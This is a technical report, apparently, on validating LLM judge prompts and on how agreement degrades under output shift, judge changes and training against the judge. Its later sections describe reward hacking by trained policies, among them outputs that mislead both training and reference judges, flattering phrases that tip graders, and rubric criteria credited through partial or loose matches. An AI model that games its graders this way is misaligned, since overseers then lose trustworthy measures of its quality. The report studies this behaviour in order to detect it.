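# Keeping a validated judge prompt valid as policies and judge models change

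## What validating a judge prompt shows, and what it assumes

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using a large language model to grade another model's outputs. Developers adopted it because human grading is slow and costly, while a model can grade every reply a chatbot sends. The developer writes a judge prompt, which contains the instructions, criteria and examples that tell the grading model, called the judge model, what to look for. The judge is the judge model together with its prompt and decoding settings, such as temperature, which controls how random its text is. Changing the prompt therefore creates a different judge, even if the model stays the same. The model being graded is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation to an action, in this case a user's request to a reply.

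Developers use the grades to measure a policy, for instance to decide which of two versions to ship, and as a reward for training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the policy produces outputs, the judge grades them, and an update rule makes highly graded outputs more likely. Training demands far more of the judge than measurement does, because it favours anything that raises the grade, including outputs the judge grades highly by mistake. Past some point, higher grades can stop corresponding to better outputs (overoptimization).

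### Checking a judge against human labels

Developers usually validate a judge prompt with a small experiment. They ask people to label a sample of outputs, called the validation set, then run the judge on the same outputs and count how often its labels match the human ones. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, six annotators labelled 30 responses each, so 90 responses received two human labels. The judge matched individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators matched each other 88.9% of the time. It makes sense to compare the judge's rate with the human rate, because we can't expect a judge to match individual annotators much more closely than they match each other.

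Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge's grade matches the human label. When grades are pass or fail, it combines two rates. The true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of outputs people labeled good that the judge passes. The true-negative rate, or specificity, is the share of outputs people labeled bad that the judge fails. Papers about defect detection often use "positive" to mean a defect, which swaps the two rates, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

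Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are two other common measures of agreement. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what their label frequencies would produce by chance, scaled so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle more than two raters and ordered or numerical scales. In *EUDAIMONIA*, kappa was 0.71 between judge and annotators and 0.76 between annotators.

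The choice of measure can change which judge a developer picks. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compared two judges on 1,000 labelled outputs, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless outputs. The other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second, laxer judge has the higher percent agreement, 90% to 85%, because most of the outputs are harmless. If violations and harmless outputs were equally common, the stricter judge would lead, 81% to 75%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations caught and the share of harmless outputs cleared. Unlike kappa and alpha, it does not change just because the mix of good and bad outputs does, and Collot and colleagues recommend it for that stability.

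### What the number averages over

Validation estimates one judge's agreement with human labels, averaged over a joint distribution of prompts, outputs and labels. Prompts x come from a distribution p(x), the policy produces an output y from π(y | x), and a person assigns a label h from H(h | x, y). Agreement is the probability that the judge's grade J(x, y) equals h when all three are drawn from p(x) · π(y | x) · H(h | x, y). It therefore depends on the policy, the users and the labellers, which the claim "this judge prompt is 90% accurate" leaves out.

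Published validations often cover a narrower range of cases than the judge is then used to grade. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in AI agents, the judge reached 92.67% accuracy against annotators' labels on 300 answers, all from GPT-5.2. Sampling error on 300 items is about three percentage points either way, but that margin covers only the variation between samples of GPT-5.2 answers, not the effect of switching to another model's answers. *AMA-Bench* also compares its judge with four alternatives, but on the same 300 answers.

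Agreement between judges and people also depends on the prompts in the validation sample. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research-integrity norms, includes a human audit of 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing the request. Agreement varied with the framing and was lowest on covert requests, where the human annotators also agreed least with each other. An overall agreement figure from such an audit weights the five framings equally, so it would be lower on traffic made up mostly of covert requests.

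A judge's agreement with the labels can vary widely between benchmarks, so the figure from any one of them doesn't describe the judge in general. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judge models on three public test sets. Llama 3.3 70B matched the labels on 84% of items in MT-Bench, 66% in JudgeBench and 89% in RewardBench, excluding comparisons that the human labellers had called a tie. Some of this variation comes from the labels rather than the outputs being judged, because MT-Bench records expert preferences while JudgeBench records objective correctness.

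### Four conditions and three kinds of change

The agreement measured in validation applies to new outputs only while four things stay the same: the judge model, the judge prompt and settings, the distribution of outputs (including the prompts that elicit them), and the human standard.

Either condition on the judge can break when the provider replaces the model behind an API or a colleague tightens the wording of the criteria. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that a score can then move even though every response has stayed the same.

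An output shift breaks the condition on outputs even though the judge has not changed. Training the policy causes such a shift by design, and a new policy version or a new group of users with different questions also causes one.

A standard change is a change in what people count as good. It can happen when a company rewrites its refund rules and a previously correct reply becomes wrong, but it can also happen unannounced while people are labelling. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine participants who graded model outputs with the help of an evaluation tool. Two of them required extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. The paper calls this criteria drift. Because the participants revised their criteria in response to the outputs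 they saw, an output shift can cause a standard change, and new labels may then reflect both.

The literature has no settled vocabulary here, and papers use "judge drift" for different problems. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses it for a change in the judge itself, such as a silent version update. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a fixed judge that loses agreement because the cases have changed, and counts changed application policies among the causes. A test built for the first kind of drift would miss most cases of the second. This report therefore uses the terms judge change, output shift and standard change.

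### A customer-support example

Suppose a company validates a judge on 1,000 support replies, 800 of which people rated good. The judge passes 760 of the 800 good replies, a true-positive rate of 95%, and fails 140 of the 200 bad ones, a true-negative rate of 70%. It agrees with people on 900 replies, or 90%.

The company then opens the chatbot to billing disputes, which it handles badly, and only 200 replies in 1,000 are good. The judge hasn't changed. It still passes 95% of the good replies (190 of 200) and fails 70% of the bad ones (560 of 800), so agreement is 75%.

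| Share of good replies | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy | Share the judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.68 | 82.5% | 82% |
| 20% | 75% | 0.45 | 82.5% | 43% |

The last column gives the figure a dashboard would show. It is two points too high at first and 23 points too high afterwards, so a 60-point fall in quality appears as a 39-point fall. Agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. If 95% of replies were good, agreement would rise to about 94%, but the judge would still pass three in ten bad replies.

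As long as the two rates hold, this distortion has a cure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for medical screening tests:

estimated share good = (share passed + true-negative rate − 1) / (true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1)

With the figures above, (0.43 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) gives 0.20, the correct value. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased when the mix of good and bad outputs changes, provided the judge's error rates on good outputs and on bad outputs are the same as in validation. They motivate this condition by noting that people commonly use the same judge and prompting strategy on both datasets.

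The practice does not guarantee that the condition holds. Suppose the billing replies are polite, well formatted and wrong, and the judge fails only 40% of the bad ones instead of 70%. It now passes 67% of all replies. Correcting this figure with the old rates gives an estimate of 57%, but the true share of good replies is still 20%. Agreement has dropped to 51%, and the company could not detect the drop from the judge's grades alone.

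A judge's true-positive rate can differ between policies in real data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B grade answers to biology questions from two models of similar accuracy. Its true-positive rate was 97.5% on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 74.6% on answers from Gemma 3 12B. The raw pass rates put Qwen about 11 points ahead, although Gemma 3 was actually about 5 points more accurate. Correcting the pass rates with the judge's rates on Qwen's answers made the error larger. The labels came from an answer key, but the judge graded the reasoning with the final answer letter removed, so some of its apparent misses may be correct answers with thin reasoning. On mathematics questions, the two true-positive rates were much closer, at 91.9% and 87.8%. The rates can therefore be stable across policies, but a developer has to check them for each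 one.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measures the error rates of a GPT-5.4 judge on 164 labelled pairs of items from peer reviews and applies them to 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs from two human reviewers, and the paper calls the transfer to such pairs "plausible but untested". That description seems to fit most reuse of a validated judge.

A judge can also fail so completely that its reported defect rate cannot be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) covers transaction agents in production, where the judge reported a defect rate of 0% and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula cannot turn a reported rate of zero into a rate above zero, so only the human labels revealed the problem.

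### Which study can detect which change

To attribute a difference in grades to one cause, a study has to hold the other conditions constant. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) kept a pool of research proposals and the prompts fixed and replaced only the judge model. Differences in grades larger than the noise of repeated grading are then due to the judge. This design can't detect output shift, because the pool contains nothing the policy produced after the pool was fixed.

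| Comparison | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new judge on the same frozen outputs | Judge change | Whether the new grades are closer to human labels; output shift; standard change |
| Current judge on frozen outputs with frozen human labels (an anchor set) | Judge change, and whether it moved towards or away from those labels | Output shift; standard change |
| Unchanged judge on new outputs with fresh human labels | Output shift, if the labellers' standard has held | Standard change as a separate cause |
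| Fresh human labels on old outputs | Standard change | Judge change; output shift |
| Training run graded by the training judge and a stronger reference judge | Output shift that training causes, as far as the reference judge tracks people | Errors that both judges share; standard change |

Relabelling old outputs needs a baseline because people disagree even when the standard hasn't changed. In *EUDAIMONIA*, paired annotators differed on about one response in nine. In a live system, comparing the judge's grades with fresh human labels on current outputs is the only check that all three changes can affect, so a fall in agreement doesn't show which change caused it. Identifying the cause also requires the anchor set and some relabelling. Simulated monitoring, in which an experimenter inserts a known change into a stream of graded outputs, measures how often a procedure detects the change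 and identifies its cause correctly, but not how often such changes happen in practice. Theory can't be used to detect a change in a particular system, but it can explain why training against a judge would shift outputs in a way that lowers agreement.

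## Why training against a judge undermines its measured agreement: the theory

When a company opens a chatbot to new users, the outputs change for reasons unrelated to the judge, and agreement may fall, as it did with the billing disputes, or rise. But when a model is trained against the judge, the judge's grades determine which outputs become more common, so bad outputs that the judge overrates can make up a growing share of what it grades.

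### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score for a reply y to a prompt x as a sum:

J(x, y) = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the part of the score that comes from features the judge rewards for no good reason, such as length, flattery or self-praise. Noise is the part that varies from one grading to the next. Noise mostly averages out over a long training run, but bias does not, and an update rule that uses only the total score can't separate bias from quality. Wang and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls.

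Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to where it started. The standard measure of distance is the KL divergence. For each output of the new policy, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the output is under the new policy than under the old one, then average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two identical policies are 0 nats apart. Training then tries to maximize the average score minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives in an equivalent form:

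new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(J(x, y)/λ)

A small λ means a weak penalty and strong pressure towards high scores. Leaving noise aside, differentiating the new policy's averages with respect to the pressure 1/λ gives, for any one prompt:

rate of change of average quality = Var(quality) + Cov(quality, bias)

rate of change of average bias = Var(bias) + Cov(quality, bias)

If quality and bias are unrelated, the averages of both rise. Average quality starts to fall once their covariance is negative and larger in size than the variance of quality. Training pushes outputs towards that state because it first removes those with low scores, leaving outputs with similar, high totals of quality and bias. Among outputs with the same total, those with more bias must have lower quality.

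### A three-type example

Suppose a policy's outputs come in three types. Good outputs make up 60%, and the judge accepts them with a score of 8. Another 38% are bad, and the judge rejects them with a score of 2. The remaining 2% are also bad, but the judge accepts them with a score of 10. The judge disagrees with people only on these, so its agreement is 98%.

If we now train the policy with λ = 0.5, the solution above multiplies each type's share by exp(score/0.5) and rescales the shares to sum to one. Overrated outputs score 2 points more than good ones, so their share grows by a factor of exp(4), about 55, relative to the share of good outputs. Overrated outputs then make up about 65% of the total and good outputs about 35%, while the rejected type practically disappears. Agreement falls to about 35%, at a KL divergence of about 2.1 nats, even though the judge would still give every output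 the same score as before.

| Penalty weight λ | KL divergence (nats) | Good outputs | Overrated outputs | Average score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 60% | 2% | 5.8 | 98% |
| 4 | 0.18 | 84% | 5% | 7.4 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 89% | 8% | 8.0 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 80% | 20% | 8.4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 35% | 65% | 9.3 | 35% |

The numbers here are made up, but they illustrate how agreement and quality can move separately. Agreement falls from the start, while the share of good outputs first climbs from 60% to 89%. A drop in agreement during training therefore doesn't prove that the policy has become worse. The average score rises in every row, so a developer watching only the score would miss both the loss of agreement and the later loss of quality.

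The Rogan–Gladen correction fails here, as it did with the polite but wrong billing replies, because the judge's true-negative rate drops from 95% before training to almost zero at λ = 0.5. The corrected estimate of the share of good outputs would be almost 100%, when the true share is 35%.

The outcome depends heavily on the scores the judge gives to the outputs it misjudges. If the overrated type scores 7 instead of 10, validation still shows 98% agreement, because the judge still accepts those outputs. But good outputs now score higher than the overrated type, so training at λ = 0.5 shrinks that type to under half a percent and agreement rises to 99.6%. The theory therefore predicts that agreement will fall when the policy can produce bad outputs that outscore its good ones, not every time a policy is trained. Percent agreement doesn't measure whether the policy can produce such outputs.

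Rare mistakes matter for the same reason. If the overrated type scored 10 but made up only 0.1% of outputs, a random validation set of 300 would contain no examples of it about three times in four. Halving λ to 0.25 would still raise its share to 83% of the policy's outputs.

Agreement can still fall sharply when a judge returns only pass or fail, even though an overrated output can no longer outscore a good one. With such a judge, agreement in the three-type example would never drop below about 97%. But training reweights outputs separately for each prompt, and on hard prompts a policy may have few good outputs. Suppose that on one prompt 1% of outputs are good, 5% are bad but pass, and the rest are bad and fail. Agreement starts at 95%. Under strong pressure only the passing outputs remain, five bad ones for each good one, and agreement drops to 17%.

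All these figures describe the optimum, which a real training run may never reach. A run can reinforce only outputs that the policy samples, and developers usually stop long before the policy converges.

### How far agreement can move

A developer might hope that a small KL divergence guarantees that agreement has held, and to a limited extent it does. On each output the judge either agrees with the human label or doesn't, so average agreement can't change by more than the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new policies assign to any set of outputs. Pinsker's inequality caps that distance:

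change in agreement ≤ √(KL/2)

Mroueh uses the same inequality to show a limit on how much any bounded reward can improve. The limit on agreement also holds only if the prompts, the judge and the human standard stay the same.

At 0.02 nats the cap is 10 percentage points, so a judge with 98% agreement could fall to 88% at worst. At 2 nats the cap is 100 points, which is no limit at all. Actual changes can be much smaller than the cap. In the three-type example, agreement drops by less than 3 points at 0.18 nats, where the cap is 30.

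Even mild selection removes most of this guarantee. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n outputs for a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Many papers assumed that the KL divergence of this procedure was exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, but under more realistic assumptions Mroueh proves only that it can't exceed that value. He also bounds the total variation distance directly, and by that bound choosing the better of two outputs can shift agreement by up to 25 points, and choosing the best of 16 by up to 78.

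A different kind of guarantee concerns the quality of the outputs instead of agreement. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a reasonable proxy as a score that correlates with true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and they show cases where optimizing the proxy destroys that correlation. If r is the correlation before training, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

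Both gains are in standard deviations under the starting policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between policies. It penalizes outputs that were rare before training far more than KL does, because its penalty grows in proportion to the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, while KL's grows only with the logarithm of that ratio.

In the three-type example, the correlation between the score and being good starts at 0.93. At λ = 2, the theorem guarantees that the share of good outputs rises by at least 24 percentage points, and it actually rises by 29. At λ = 0.5, the theorem allows a fall of up to 25 points, and the actual fall is just under 25. The bound can therefore be quite tight, but it becomes useless at larger distances because χ² is always at least exp(KL) − 1, which is more than 400 at 6 nats. At that distance, with a correlation of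 0.93, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the average score rises by more than seven standard deviations, and on the example's ten-point scale it can rise by less than one and a half.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared the two penalties in training, with a large reward model standing in for true reward. For a language model, having a penalty mattered much more than which one it was. The median true reward was 16.94 with the best χ² penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty, and 9.16 with no penalty, compared with 16.37 for the starting policy. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the spread between KL runs with different random seeds.

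The distribution of the judge's errors also affects what a KL penalty can achieve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as true utility plus an error. When the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, some policies get an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet are no more useful than it. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 can't fail this way, because its scores have a ceiling, but that doesn't guarantee that training against it will improve true utility. The paper's positive result, that true utility keeps growing as the penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed, assumes that errors are independent of quality and that utility has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues say independence seems to fail in practice. It also fails in the three-type example,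 where every error falls on a bad output.

### The overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are language models with an added output that returns a single number, trained to predict which of two replies people prefer. Collecting enough human labels to trace a whole curve would have cost too much, so they replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the "gold" score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

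The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization works against it. The values of both depend on the optimization method and the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives the location of the peak:

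| Method | d at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | 4 times the KL at the peak |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β exp(α/β − 1) | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They note that the reinforcement learning curve probably doesn't hold near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at zero.

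They connect the two coefficients to different kinds of error. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for lucky noise, but the gold score would still keep rising. Such noise can't explain the downturn, which they attribute mainly to outputs leaving the range the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. In the terms used above, this is bias that grows as the policy moves.

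Larger reward models and more training data delayed or softened the decline. Policy size made little difference to where it began. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But the optimization method mattered a great deal. Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, so a developer can't apply a KL limit that worked for one method to the other.

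At a given KL divergence, the policy reached the same gold score whatever the strength of the KL penalty, even with no penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) later reported a consistent result with a fine-tuned language-model judge, where none of the four penalty weights tried prevented reward hacking. The theory above gives a reason to expect this, since λ controls how far the policy moves but not which outputs the judge overrates.

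Fresh labels do change that. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of splitting training into k rounds and training a new reward model on new labels before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the final gold score rises by βd log k and the peak moves k times as far out. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to break down when rounds are very short.

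### Later scaling-law work

Some training methods adjust the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to one from the dataset. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, and runs with loose KL limits often peaked after a quarter of the training data.

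Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in win rates is therefore better established than any formula for it. GPT-4 is itself a prompted judge, so the curves show when the outputs stopped winning under GPT-4, which may not be when they would have stopped winning with human judges.

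These curves have a coefficient for how well the reward model holds up but don't say how it depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, try to fill that gap. In their model each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed quality, and the developer learns about quality only from M pairwise comparisons. With a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

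√min(log M, K)

M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows like √(2 log m). More KL can't help once the policy already chooses the best replies the data can identify. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and smaller reward models trained on its preferences. For the smallest of these, with noise-free labels and best-of-n selection, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, and a paired test could not distinguish the two fits. The tests on larger reward models favoured √(log M). The experiments selected or reweighted replies from a fixed policy rather than training the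 policy, and no people labelled the replies.

### What the curves leave open for prompted judges

Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues fitted their curves to trained reward models. A developer can't look up α and β for a prompted judge, because those coefficients vary with the reward model's size and training data, and a judge prompt has no comparable training set. The number of validation labels can't stand in for M, because the developer uses those labels to check the judge or, at most, to choose between prompts, while most of the judge's ability to assess quality comes from the judge model's earlier training. A prompted judge's scores are also usually bounded, unlike a typical reward model's. And the curves track the quality of the outputs, so even a curve that located the peak accurately wouldn't show how far the judge's agreement had fallen by that point. In the three-type example,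 agreement had already fallen by about 6 points at λ = 2, the row with the most good outputs.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the closest scaling study for judges that write their verdicts as text. Most of its judges were fine-tuned to compare stories, and the reference was a larger fine-tuned model, not people. Policy ratings rose with judge size, but Raychev et al. call their fits to this trend descriptive, and their data do not establish a safe KL threshold. In the range they tested, weaker regularization generally led to higher ratings from the reference.

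They also compared successive versions of one judge as it was being fine-tuned. A version that matched the reference on 79.2% of a fixed set of story pairs trained a better policy, by the reference's ratings, than a later version that matched it on 82.3%. A judge that makes fewer mistakes can still be worse to train against, because percent agreement counts all mistakes equally, while training pushes the policy toward outputs that the judge overrates.

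## Training experiments: when the judge's score rises and a stronger judge's does not

To find out whether training exploits a judge, researchers have a second judge grade the same outputs. They train a policy to raise the grades of the first judge, called the training judge, and save checkpoints of the policy at regular intervals. Each checkpoint answers the same set of prompts kept out of training, and both the training judge and a reference judge grade the answers. The reference judge is a stronger model or panel of models whose grades aren't used in training. If both judges' average grades rise, the training judge's grades still track quality as measured by the reference judge. If the training judge's average keeps rising while the reference judge's levels off or falls, the policy is probably gaining from outputs that the training judge overrates.

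Gao and colleagues produced their curves this way, using trained reward models in both roles. Four studies from 2026 use all or part of this design with judges that grade from written instructions.

All four train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, often eight, and the judge scores them. The update then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

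advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation means that even a tiny bias can steer training when answers are otherwise tied. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but the judge gives seven of them 0.80 and the eighth 0.81 because it contains a flattering phrase. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1.00.

### Agreement before training did not predict the result

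*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* comes closest to testing whether a judge's validation figure predicts the results of training against it. The reference judge, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, scored a large set of outputs from 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges to reproduce those scores. Some gave a score directly, while the reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the reference on 738 other outputs, using Krippendorff's alpha (multiplied by 100 here). They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

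All the non-reasoning judges failed. Most of the policies trained against them reached the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while the reference judge's scores rose and then fell sharply. With larger training judges, the reference judge's scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the largest.

| Training judge | Alpha with the reference judge before training | Did the reference judge's scores keep rising? |
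|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | No |

Policies exploited even the judge with the highest agreement in the table, a 14B judge that also received rubrics (lists of criteria that the reference judge had written for each prompt). The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than one point of alpha but led to opposite curves. One had first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, while the other had only received a reward for matching its scores.

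Agreement was more informative among judges built the same way. The researchers made three versions of the 8B reasoning judge, which wrote about 40, 200 and 980 tokens of reasoning before scoring. Alpha rose with reasoning length, from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and on average the policies improved in the same order. So a developer could reasonably use agreement to choose between two reasoning lengths for the same judge, but using it to choose between a reasoning judge and a non-reasoning one would have led to the wrong choice.

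The four KL penalties that failed in this study had weights ranging from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers tried them with the 14B non-reasoning judge.

Most developers who write a judge prompt do not fine-tune the judge on 164,000 examples. One run was closer to ordinary practice and used Qwen3 4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning. The scores this judge gave rose quickly during training, but the reference judge's scores showed only limited improvement.

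### When the reference judge is misled too

At least one of the rising curves in the table does not reflect better answers. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from that policy, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained against the 4B reasoning judge, and found that it had learned a consistent way of writing that misled both the training judge and the reference judge. The reference judge's scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which the researchers take as a sign that the policy had found a strategy that worked.

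The same outputs also misled GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the experiment. In the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts, and the policies built on the other two base models didn't match its results.

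The judge prompt already told the reference judge to give very low scores to outputs written to manipulate the grade. The researchers revised the prompt several times, adding rules aimed at the specific pattern they had found, but GPT-OSS-120B still failed to detect it.

Both judges may have failed together because the training judge, in learning to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning, also picked up its blind spots. A policy that exploited a weakness in one would then exploit it in the other. With judges that were not trained on this reasoning, policies produced outputs that only the training judge scored too highly, so the two judges' scores diverged. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, a reference judge is least useful for detecting this failure when the training judge was built to resemble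 it.

### Counting the credits that a stronger panel rejects

An average score doesn't show which of the judge's mistakes a policy is exploiting. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked at individual criteria. Each prompt came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". The judge, which they call a verifier, decided whether each criterion was met, and the reward was the weighted share that it marked as met. The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

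Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues had the untrained policy, Qwen2.5 7B, answer 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and compared several candidate judges' verdicts with the panel's majority vote. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, used here as a training judge, agreed on 92% in both fields. They then trained one policy against each judge in each field.

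The 83% agreement overstates how reliable GPT-4o-mini's credits were. It wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The panel found that the untrained policy met only about a quarter of the criteria, so GPT-4o-mini must have credited roughly 28% of them. More than a third of its credits were therefore mistakes before training began.

To follow these mistakes through training, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps they take the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous checkpoint, and work out how many of them the whole panel rejects:

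exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion that any panel member accepts doesn't count as exploited, which makes the measure conservative.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement before training | Exploitation rate during training |
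|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, GPT-4o-mini's scores for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters rose by the same amount, about 25 points, so the effect isn't limited to one small model.

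Agreement before training ranked these two judges correctly, unlike in the experiments with reasoning judges. The gap between them was much wider, 9 points in medicine and 16 in science, and both judges graded the same way. It seems reasonable to use agreement to rule out a poor judge, but not to choose between good ones a few points apart. The evidence for even this is weak, because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

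The exploitation rate of 39% at the first checkpoint mostly reflects mistakes that GPT-4o-mini was already making, so the rise matters more than the level. The rate may rise because the policy is producing more outputs that the judge overrates, or because the policy has stopped improving and random mistakes make up more of the few credits it still gains. In either case, the panel no longer confirms most of the improvement that the training judge reports.

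The medical runs were also checked on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 graded each checkpoint's answers to 1,000 of these conversations. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report that this drop erased 25% of the gain, but the scores in their table give 19%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end. Training with the weak judge therefore still improved the policy on this benchmark. The main harm was that the policy improved less than it could have, whereas the non-reasoning judges had caused a collapse.

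Mahmoud and colleagues also used language models to describe and sort all 53,447 exploited credits, which fell into three types of similar size:

- **Partial credit (36%).** The criterion requires several things, and the judge accepts an answer with only some of them.
- **Reading between the lines (35%).** The answer never states the required claim or the reason for it, but the judge treats it as stated.
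- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer covers the right topic or a related idea without making the specific claim.

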